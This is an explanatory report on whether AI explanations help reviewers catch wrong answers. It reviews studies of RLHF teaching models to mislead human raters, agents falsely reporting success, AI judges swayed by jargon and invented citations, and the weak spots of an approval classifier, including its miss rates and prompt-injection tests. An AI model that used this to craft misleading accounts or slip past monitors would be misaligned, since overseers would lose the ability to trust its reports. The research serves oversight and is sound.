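None of this measures how many approvals of harmful actions are due to wording. An experiment could do so by pairing the same commands, some harmful and some harmless, with either plain or technical accounts. It would record which commands were approved by reviewers with different levels of technical knowledge. The harmless commands would show if technical wording makes reviewers reject more commands in general, harmful or not.

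## Do an AI's explanations help someone who cannot check its answer?

Reviewers who can't judge an agent's work often have only its explanation to rely on. The explanation may lead them to a mistake or just make a wrong answer easier to accept. In the most direct test so far, people who mostly couldn't solve a set of science problems accepted about half of an AI's wrong answers, whether or not the AI explained them.

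### Problems that readers could follow but not solve

Explanations should be tested on people who can't work out the answer themselves, because those who can don't need the explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) therefore recruited high school graduates for *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* and gave them problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants had studied enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but few could have solved the problems.

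Each person saw eight problems, each with an answer from the AI model DeepSeek R1, and judged whether the answer was correct. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and each correct judgement earned 25 cents. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the model's full reasoning text (its trace), and a third saw the answer with a short summary of the trace. The other two groups saw the answer with an explanation that another model wrote afterwards. In one group the explanation argued that the answer was correct, and in the other it gave arguments for and against the answer.

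| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument that the answer is correct | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Each false acceptance rate (wrong answers accepted) rests on about 100 judgements. The widest gap is between the one-sided argument (58.0%) and the arguments for and against (46.9%). Chance would produce a gap that large about 12% of the time if every judgement were independent. They were not independent, because each person made four, so the evidence is weaker than that. False acceptance was seven points lower with the arguments for and against than with the bare answer, a difference that chance would produce about 31% of the time.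 Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust", but they report no significance tests.

The results in the paper's table are also more favourable to explanations than its conclusions are. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. The full trace raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of correct answers by almost as much. These are the clearest effects in the study, but they could still be due to chance, given the several comparisons made. According to the paper, only the format with arguments both for and against the answer improved judgement of both correct and wrong answers, but the summary also improved both, by smaller margins.

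None of the formats made participants good at telling correct answers from wrong ones, so approval from such a reviewer is very weak evidence that an answer is right. Participants were 1.4 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one when they saw the arguments for and against it, and 1.1 times as likely when they saw only the answer.

### What the reader already knows

Participants also rated how well they knew each problem. Those who said they couldn't solve it judged 46.7% of bare answers correctly, slightly worse than chance. Their accuracy was 51.2% with the one-sided argument and between 56.7% and 58.9% with the other three formats. The full trace gave the highest accuracy and also the lowest false trust.

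People who said they knew the answer did best without help. They judged 80.0% of answers correctly when the answers were shown on their own, but only 61.5% when they came with arguments for and against. This group was probably small, since the researchers had looked for people who wouldn't know the answers. Still, reading a list of possible objections could easily lead someone to abandon a correct judgement.

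Such objections can be weak. In one problem that Palod and colleagues reproduce, DeepSeek had answered correctly, and the case against its answer was a list of possible mistakes, such as a wrong sign that would have led to a different option. A reader who can't do the calculation can't tell whether the mistake occurred. But seeing both sides didn't just make people more doubtful in general, because they also accepted more correct answers than people who saw only the answer.

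As in the experiments on jargon, people's satisfaction with an explanation was a poor guide to its quality. In 83.0% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the real trace. Yet a different model had written the argument afterwards from only the question and the answer. Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't. Their judgements were more accurate when they didn't find it helpful (66.7% against 55.8%).

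### Training a model to win approval

One reason to distrust a convincing explanation is that developers train models partly on what convinces people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model to earn higher predicted ratings.

The incentive to mislead comes from simple arithmetic. Let *q* be the share of answers that are correct, *h* the share of correct answers that people approve, and *w* the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

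approval = *q* × *h* + (1 − *q*) × *w*.

Training raises approval in whatever way is easiest. The model can become right more often, which raises *q*, or its wrong answers can become more convincing, which raises *w*. Suppose that half its answers are correct and people approve 70% of the correct ones and 41% of the wrong ones. If *w* rises to 65%, approval rises by 12 points even though the model is right no more often. To get the same rise by being right more often, the model would have to go from 50% correct to 91%. Training can therefore favour more convincing wrong answers even if nobody intends to deceive.

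Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small models. One answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer. The other model wrote short programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

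| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the increase, because the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained reading model was better at inventing plausible evidence and at arguing consistently for one option, while the untrained version sometimes switched options partway through its argument. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed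 the first. The training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, which makes this result less surprising.

### A dispute about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found that the training had left the reading model little chance to be right. The program cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. In the equation, *q* was stuck near 50%, so approval could rise only through more convincing arguments.

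They then reran one of the two reading setups with the whole passage, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw the model earn more reward while becoming less correct. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it didn't fall as it had in the original setup.

This rerun doesn't settle the matter, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human judging or the programming task. They found that the original program for the programming task had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model towards dense code. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in normal training.

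*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argued that cutting inputs short is common outside the largest companies, and that a reward model that isn't given the passage simulates people who have no time to read it. The second point fairly describes some reviewers, but the 2024 paper hadn't mentioned either choice.

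So the increases of 18 to 24 points shouldn't be applied to current agents, but the conditions that produced them can still arise in agents' work. If a task is too hard for the agent and the people or tests grading its work can't detect this, training will reward an account that sounds right.

### Sources and visible contradictions

People did somewhat better when they could compare the AI's answer with something else. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw eight responses from a fictional AI, half of them wrong. The responses came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

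| Shown with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so many participants probably agreed with a wrong answer because they already believed it. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the levels of agreement. Explanations increased agreement with both correct and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with correct answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones by ten points, but most of that benefit disappeared when an explanation was added.

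Sources would probably have helped more if people had opened them. Participants clicked on a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one, and 189 of the 308 never did. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked still gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose for themselves whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

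Contradictions within an explanation also helped people reject wrong answers. One response claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three questions had such contradictions, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so the questions may have differed in other ways. Most agents' accounts are long or take specialist knowledge to understand, and Kim and colleagues note that a contradiction in such text may have little or no effect.

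Readers can miss flaws in an AI's reasoning if they like the conclusion. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, inserted omissions, contradictions or invented details into AI reasoning about moral scenarios and showed it to 800 people. Participants' trust often depended on whether they agreed with the outcome, regardless of the flaws, and a confident tone made them examine the reasoning less. A deliberately false explanation can do more harm than a verdict alone. In an MIT Media Lab experiment with nearly 600 people, an AI that misjudged news headlines amplified misinformation when it gave reasons for its verdicts.

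### Law-school questions

The best result for explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. An AI had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. When the AI was wrong, students who saw an AI-written explanation rejected its answer and chose the right one 47.5% of the time, compared with 36.2% for those who saw an explanation by a human expert and 27.5% for those who saw only the answer.

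The AI's explanations also increased agreement with its correct answers, from 62.5% to 89.2%. As a result, these students answered 72.5% of all questions correctly, compared with 60% for the AI alone. In many experiments, people with an AI's help do worse than the AI by itself.

With 20 students per group, the recovery rates correspond to 38 and 22 out of 80 judgements. If the judgements were independent, chance would produce a difference that large about 1% of the time. The paper's own test is hard to interpret because the paper reports the same statistic for recovery and for overall accuracy, and one of the two is probably a copying error. Recovery is stricter than the catch rate, since a student who rejected the AI's wrong answer and then picked another wrong one didn't count as recovering. The false acceptance rate with explanations was therefore at most 52.5%, which is close to what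 Palod and colleagues found.

A much larger experiment with similar questions found no such benefit. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people worked on ten LSAT-style problems with an AI that was right on half of them. A summary of the AI's reasoning increased people's trust but not their scores. Those who saw a full reasoning trace scored lower than those who saw only the answer, though the trace came from a different model and they had to press a button to see the AI's answer. All three groups substantially overestimated how well they had done.

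The two studies are hard to reconcile. Cohen and colleagues showed an explanation written to justify the answer, while Fernandes and colleagues showed a summary of the model's working, which may be harder to compare with the question. The students may also have been more used to formal reasoning than the other participants, or the smaller study's result may be due to chance. Until someone repeats that study with more people, its 47.5% is best treated as a sign of what explanations can do in good conditions.

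The same team's experiment with visual puzzles suggests that the task matters too. Participants had to work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing one. With written AI explanations, they recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, the lowest rate of any format, though the differences between formats could be due to chance. In a separate test, 27 people saw the AI's answer first and then its explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing the explanation left it about the same, at 48.8%, but made them more confident.

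### Does the explanation make checking cheaper?

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, summarize an idea from earlier research that could explain much of this. The idea is that explanations help only if people can use them to verify the answer, and people verify only if it takes little enough effort.

A simple model makes the idea more precise. Let *e* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that an item is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, *L* the time that the mistake would cost her, and *t* the time that the check takes. The check is worth doing if

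*e* × *d* × *L* > *t*.

Suppose that one item in 200 is wrong, a check catches half of all mistakes, and each missed mistake wastes ten hours. It is then worth spending at most a minute and a half checking each item. If half the items are wrong, as in most of these experiments, it is worth spending up to two and a half hours. People therefore have much more reason to check when mistakes are frequent, provided they realize how frequent the mistakes are.

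An explanation can help by reducing *t* or raising *d*. But a convincing explanation also lowers *e*, because the reader thinks a mistake is less likely, and this makes her less inclined to check. Whether she is better off depends on which effect is larger.

Most of the results fit the idea that an explanation helps when it makes the answer easier to check. Readers could check the figures for Brazil with almost no effort because both numbers were in the same paragraph. Checking a link took a click and some reading, and most people didn't do it. LSAT questions contain everything a reader needs, so she can compare each step of an explanation with the text. A written explanation of a visual puzzle is harder to use because she has to translate it back into shapes. Most of the high school graduates couldn't check an integral or a chemical reaction, and explanations hardly changed how many wrong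 answers they accepted.

One of the problems used by Palod and colleagues shows how an answer could be checked more easily. The task was to find the area under the curve *x*² cos *x* / (1 + *e*ˣ), where *e* is here the mathematical constant, between −π/2 and π/2. The four options are about 0.5, 4.5, 5.1 and 14.7. The model's trace used a symmetry argument and then integrated by parts twice, which few high school graduates could verify. But a graphing calculator shows that the curve stays below 0.55. The interval is about 3.14 wide, so the area must be less than 1.8, and only the first option fits. None of the explanations that Palod and colleagues reproduce for this problem includes that check. Similarly, it would help someone in the museum office manager's position more to learn that a command removes 4,200 customers, a number she can compare with what she knows, than to read a correct explanation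 of dead tuples.

Some results fit this explanation less well. Full traces seemed to help the people who said they couldn't solve the problem, although those people should have been the least able to check them. They may have spotted hesitations or contradictions in the text, or the result may be chance. If easier checking fully explained the results, the summaries in Fernandes and colleagues' study should also have helped at least a little. The experiments differed in their questions, models and participants as well as in how much effort checking took. A cleaner test would give everyone the same wrong answers with equally long explanations, but include a quick way to check the answer in only half of the explanations.

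The explanation format users prefer may not be the one that best helps them find mistakes. Lim and colleagues showed 50 people AI reasoning in six formats, some of it with a planted mistake. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the mistakes in plain step-by-step reasoning. The formats they preferred also led them to flag correct reasoning as wrong more often, and to have high trust but little willingness to verify.

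## Are AI reviewers less swayed by the wording?

AI judges (language models that grade or approve another model's output) still have some, but not all, of the weaknesses that researchers found in earlier ones. Scholarly language and invented citations led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to choose a false answer over a true one about a fifth of the time, while a confident tone and neat formatting rarely misled it.

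Unlike the museum's office manager, an AI reviewer understands terms like "dead tuples" and doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, the classifier's 89% catch rate didn't fall in longer sessions.

However, developers train models partly on human ratings, so an AI reviewer may pick up people's preference for text that sounds expert. A reviewer trained on much the same text as the agent may also share its blind spots. If the agent deletes old customer records on the assumption that nothing else depends on them, the reviewer might well assume the same.

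### Taste and error

Preferring one of two acceptable answers for its style isn't a mistake. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 AI judges to compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate qualities such as clarity and level of detail. When judges chose different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of a given quality, excluding two judges that depended heavily on which response came first. They often differed in what they valued. Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness, and the older Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness.

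A reviewer of database commands needs to put correctness first, but the judges agreed less about correctness than about most other qualities. When they chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Testing whether style causes errors requires pairs of answers in which one is wrong. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 500 such pairs for each of several cues. The table shows how often each model chose the correct answer.

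| What favoured the false answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarly jargon and invented citations | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| Greater length | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Confident phrasing, with the true answer hedged | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |

The main results don't include the same pairs without the added cues, so some errors may have occurred because the model didn't know the answer. But the jargon and confidence tests drew on the same collection of questions, and Opus 4.6 was right 99.0% of the time in the confidence test, so it presumably knew most of the answers in the jargon test too. The jargon appeared alongside citations and the names of institutions, so it is unclear how many errors it would cause alone.

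A warning helped the AI judges, as it had helped human code reviewers. When Yin and colleagues told the judges in advance to beware of misleading signs of authority, Opus 4.6's score rose to 90.6% and Gemma's to 74.8%. Asking Opus 4.6 to criticize its verdict afterwards corrected only 28 of its 106 mistakes, compared with 62 for the warning. It typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still called its verdict unbiased.

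Smaller models seem easier to mislead. In *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a larger model searched for styles that seven small open judges favoured, then rewrote the wrong answer in each pair in those styles. The judges' average error rate rose from 42.5% to 49.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This overstates the effect of a typical style, because the average covers only styles that had raised the error rate. The search found 48 such styles for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 27 for a larger one and 19 for the largest.

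Larger models were still sometimes misled. Lai and colleagues also used the method to build a harder set of pairs, and four of five powerful models did no better than chance on it. Since the set was designed to be difficult, those error rates don't apply to ordinary work.

### Judging one answer at a time

A reviewer at an approval prompt sees a single request, with no better one to compare it with. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven older models score answers to 4,500 questions one at a time, on a scale from 1 to 10. They then changed how the same answers were presented and had the models score them again.

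Favourable changes made little difference on average. The five kinds that tended to raise scores added an average of 0.24 points for Llama-3.1-8B, the most susceptible judge, and 0.02 for GPT-4.1, which could easily be chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, a few scholarly terms added about 0.17 points, a little extra length 0.16 and an academic citation 0.02, but a note that the answer had been carefully revised added about 0.78. Agents make a similar claim when they call their work "verified".

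Unfavourable changes, such as a note that most earlier reviewers had disliked the answer, had a larger effect. The average drop in score ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. A bad label may therefore lower the score of sound work more than a good label raises the score of bad work.

A fifth of a point changes whether an answer is approved only if its score is already close to the pass mark. The false answers in Yin and colleagues' test carried several signs of authority and were shown next to a plain competing answer, which may be why they misled even a newer and stronger judge.

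*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether AI judges accept work that had failed. Some customer-service agents had reported success when the database showed otherwise, for instance by announcing a refund that never happened. Five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read about 300 transcripts of successes, false reports of success and admitted failures. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge finds a random false report more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

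No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Transcripts with confident phrases such as "successfully" received completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

But confident wording can't be the whole problem, because no judge scored above 0.65 even when Advani removed the agent's closing message, and then all of its prose. In a second collection, the agents operated apps and ended with a status code instead of a message. The best of three judges there scored only 0.54 at telling false reports from admitted failures, and the judges tended to take a long series of actions as a sign of success. Judges that can't inspect the result have little evidence to judge by, whether or not they see the agent's prose.

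The customer-service transcripts did contain usable clues, though. A simple statistical model based on words and word pairs, trained on labelled examples, scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen.

### Does the description match the code?

A code reviewer is in a better position, because it can compare the description with the code. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on 52,127 commits, which are saved code changes with a short message. Claude Sonnet 4 had falsified 19,967 of the messages, each in one of seven ways, such as naming the wrong file, reversing what the change did or misstating its purpose.

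| Model | False messages caught | Accurate messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 85.1% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 79.9% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.1% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62.9% | 18.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 59.8% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 11.9% |

The average catch rate was 63.8%. The paper's summary gives it as 85.95%, but the results for each type of mismatch show that 85.95% is the share of accurate messages that the models recognized as accurate.

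The models caught 73% of wrong file names on average but only 47% of false purposes. In one case, a developer had removed a line of debugging code to fix a bug, and the falsified message said the purpose was better monitoring. The model gpt-oss-20B accepted the message under all four sets of instructions tested. The message described the removal correctly, and the code didn't show the real reason for it. The museum's prompt has the same problem, because "routine maintenance" is a claim about purpose that the command can't confirm.

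Newer models would probably catch more. But the test was easier than real review in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues kept a falsified message only if Claude Sonnet 4, working from the code, could tell it apart from the original. That removed many of the mismatches that a language model can't detect.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, because false descriptions are probably much rarer there than in this test, where 38% of the messages were false. By the lower estimate from Gong and colleagues' data, about 2.4% of agents' pull requests clearly misdescribe their code. If gpt-oss-20B performed as well on 1,000 agent pull requests as it did in the test, it would catch 19 of the 24 mismatches and wrongly flag 106 accurate descriptions, so about 85% of its warnings would be wrong. Telling Kimi-K2 to reason step by step raised its catch rate to 92.5%, but it also raised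 its false alarm rate to 22.4%.

The six models, each from a different developer, also tended to miss the same false messages. All six missed 1,272 of them, whereas multiplying their miss rates predicts only about 19 if their mistakes were unrelated. Some of the 1,272 may have been accurate, since a manual check suggests that about 330 of the altered messages were still true. Excluding that many still leaves more than 900 false messages that every model missed. Adding a second AI reviewer, even from another company, therefore helps less than its own catch rate suggests.

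Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* that changing the wording around code, without changing the code itself, could alter the verdicts of all eight AI reviewers they tested.

### A classifier that doesn't read the agent's prose

One way to stop the agent's wording from influencing the reviewer is to hide it from the reviewer. Anthropic did this with the classifier behind auto mode, which it described in March 2026.

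The agent can read any file, and edit files inside the user's project, without going through the classifier. The user can inspect those edits later. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier, which at the time was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with special instructions. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, without the description attached to each command or the results of earlier commands.

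The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision passes to a person.

Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. It removed the command results because they may contain planted instructions.

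Anthropic also tried adding the prose and the command results to what the classifier saw, and it performed worse on real cases of agents overreaching. The company thinks a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. But Anthropic added both kinds of text at once, so we can't tell from the comparison how much harm the prose did, and the article gives no figures for it. A version that saw only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

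The drawback is that the classifier has less context. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. In the museum's case, the classifier would receive a request to speed up a database and a command that deletes customers, which should be enough to justify a block. But it wouldn't receive the table definitions that link donations to customers, even if the agent had read them.

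Anthropic instructs the classifier to examine any script that the agent wrote during the session, but the classifier also can't see inside scripts that already existed. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in other approvers that read only the command.

### Misreading the user's consent

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

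| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 95% of the needless blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. One user had said "Clean up the PR", which doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite a shared record of the code's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording did more harm than good.

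The agent's prose can't have caused these mistakes, since the classifier never saw it. They arose because users had been imprecise about what they wanted. Each user could have clarified this in seconds, without any technical knowledge, if asked in words they understood.

The 17% is about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the quick check on these same 52 actions, which may make the classifier look better than it would on new ones.

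Auto mode did much worse on vague requests in an independent test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 system-administration requests that had a clear aim but left open the target, the permitted extent or the risk. The agent responded with 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization, partly because 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the classifier does not check.

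Of the 160 actions the classifier evaluated, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones. It therefore blocked about 30% of each group, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling the two apart. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts the 17% figure, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Their result does support the view that the classifier is weakest where the user's consent is unclear.

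### Later figures

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a further evaluation of auto mode, by the company Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt-injection attempts against Claude models succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when the newest Claude models ran without permission checks, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of that result.

In a pilot with Anthropic, the British AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains work that a command could discard. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

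The added facts come from the system itself, so they restore some of the lost context without bringing back the agent's prose. Anthropic warns that the 7% isn't a miss rate for ordinary use, and it doesn't seem to have published a newer figure for real overreaching actions.

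## Can the action be shown in a form the reviewer can check?

How a command is shown can matter a great deal, even to reviewers who know the language it is written in. Zhang, Roy and Yang asked 20 students who knew SQL, the language of database commands, to judge whether AI-written queries answered a given question (*Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, 2026). The students caught 4 of 11 wrong queries when they saw each query whole, and 10 of 11 when software had first split the same queries into small blocks.

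If a reviewer can't read SQL, the agent can describe the action in words she knows, or software can show her what the action would change. The description is easier to provide, but it helps only if it is true.

### Instructions for clear and honest summaries

Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 includes text that developers can paste into their own instructions. Under it, the model should open its final summary with one sentence on what happened, write in complete sentences and spell out terms. It should explain each file or setting it mentions separately and in plain language, and avoid arrows, stacked compound words and labels it made up while working. To keep the summary short, it should leave out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, rather than squeeze everything into fragments.

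Under these rules, the museum's agent might write, "I want to delete the 4,200 customers whose last booking was before December 1, 2025, so that the database runs faster." The office manager could object to that without any technical knowledge. But the sentence doesn't mention the donations, and writing plainly won't fix that if the agent has no information about them.

The guide instructs the model to check each progress claim against recorded results, label anything unverified, include the output of failed tests and disclose skipped steps. Anthropic reports that this instruction nearly eliminated fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them.

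This instruction should work best against claims the agent made up, such as saying that tests passed when it never ran them. It is weaker against claims that go further than their evidence. The agent that reported "no error signal at all" had run a real search, but for only one error name. A harness could help by showing the search next to the claim, but the reader would still have to know that one name isn't enough.

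### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. The verifier was initially trained with roughly a thousandth of the prover's computing power, and it stood in for a person less capable than the AI.

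In theory, a solution method is checkable if it is complete and sound. It is complete if the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. It is sound if the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one from a prover trying to fool it. Real models achieve neither perfectly, so the researchers aimed to get closer to both.

Training ran in rounds. The verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover then trained in two roles, writing convincing correct solutions in the helpful role and convincing wrong ones in the sneaky role. A solution whose verifier score was no higher than the average for its problem received a reward of −1. One that scored *s* above the average received +*s* if its correctness matched the role and −*s* if it didn't. In the next round, a fresh verifier trained on a mixture that included the earlier sneaky solutions, so the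 prover had to find new ways to make wrong solutions convincing.

To test whether people benefited too, OpenAI collected 15,983 judgements from 75 paid raters, who had at most 45 seconds per solution. For comparison, it also trained a prover rewarded only for correct answers, whose solutions grew longer and became largely unintelligible late in training. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on such highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

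The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as the starting model's solutions, although the prover now solved many more problems. But it gained only half as much accuracy as the prover trained purely for correct answers. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

The raters could presumably have solved the grade-school problems themselves with more time, so the result is better evidence about hurried readers than about readers who lack the knowledge to check. The method also requires problems with known answers and a verifier of the right size. The prover's solutions degenerated into repetitive filler when the verifier was ten times smaller, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

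### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax arose because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) separated the two by training one small model to solve math problems and another, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form a verifier could check.

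The solver alone got 57.0% of the test problems right, and 56.9% after its answers were translated. A single model trained in roughly the original way got 22.3%. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, but they noticed that the translations became shorter and better organized.

A translator could be dangerous if it also made wrong answers convincing. Kim and Lee therefore penalized the translator during training when it did so. This method requires knowing which answers are wrong, and nobody has a list of wrong answers for an agent's ordinary work.

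Stronger models don't necessarily write more useful reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, 2026) gave small models growing portions of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often they then reached the right answer. The most accurate of the 12 reasoning models, gpt-oss-120B, ranked 11th for how much its reasoning helped, while the third most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking, ranked first. Overall, accuracy and helpfulness had a weak negative correlation of −0.39. The readers were language models, so people might rank the texts differently.

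### A plain sentence can be false

Suppose the museum's agent writes, "I'll remove 4,200 old customer records. Nothing else will change." This is easy to understand, but it is false. The office manager might well have hesitated over "dead tuples", but nothing in the plain version would give her reason to. The research on jargon also found that readers of plain texts tend to overestimate how well they understand the subject.

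Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover shows how misleading a clear text can be. Its early wrong solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were correct except for one slip. One problem asked how two flatmates should split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, when a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution explained each step in full sentences, but it gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. So it rounded up to four gallons instead of three and charged each flatmate $100 instead of $75.

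In a pilot test, people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions from one round to the next. The evidence is weak because only ten people took part, and they may have grown tired as they saw the rounds in order over a month. Still, a model that can write clearly can use the same skill to hide a mistake from the reader.

A false claim is easier to test when it is made in plain language than in technical language. "Nothing else will change," for example, is a definite prediction that software can check by counting records before and after a trial run.

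### The museum's deletion as a preview

The harness could show the office manager what the command would do, instead of relying on the agent's description. Suppose the museum has 9,600 customers and 1,240 donation records.

| Kind of record | Now | Would be removed | Would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 9,600 | 4,200 | 5,400 |
| Donations | 1,240 | 310 | 930 |

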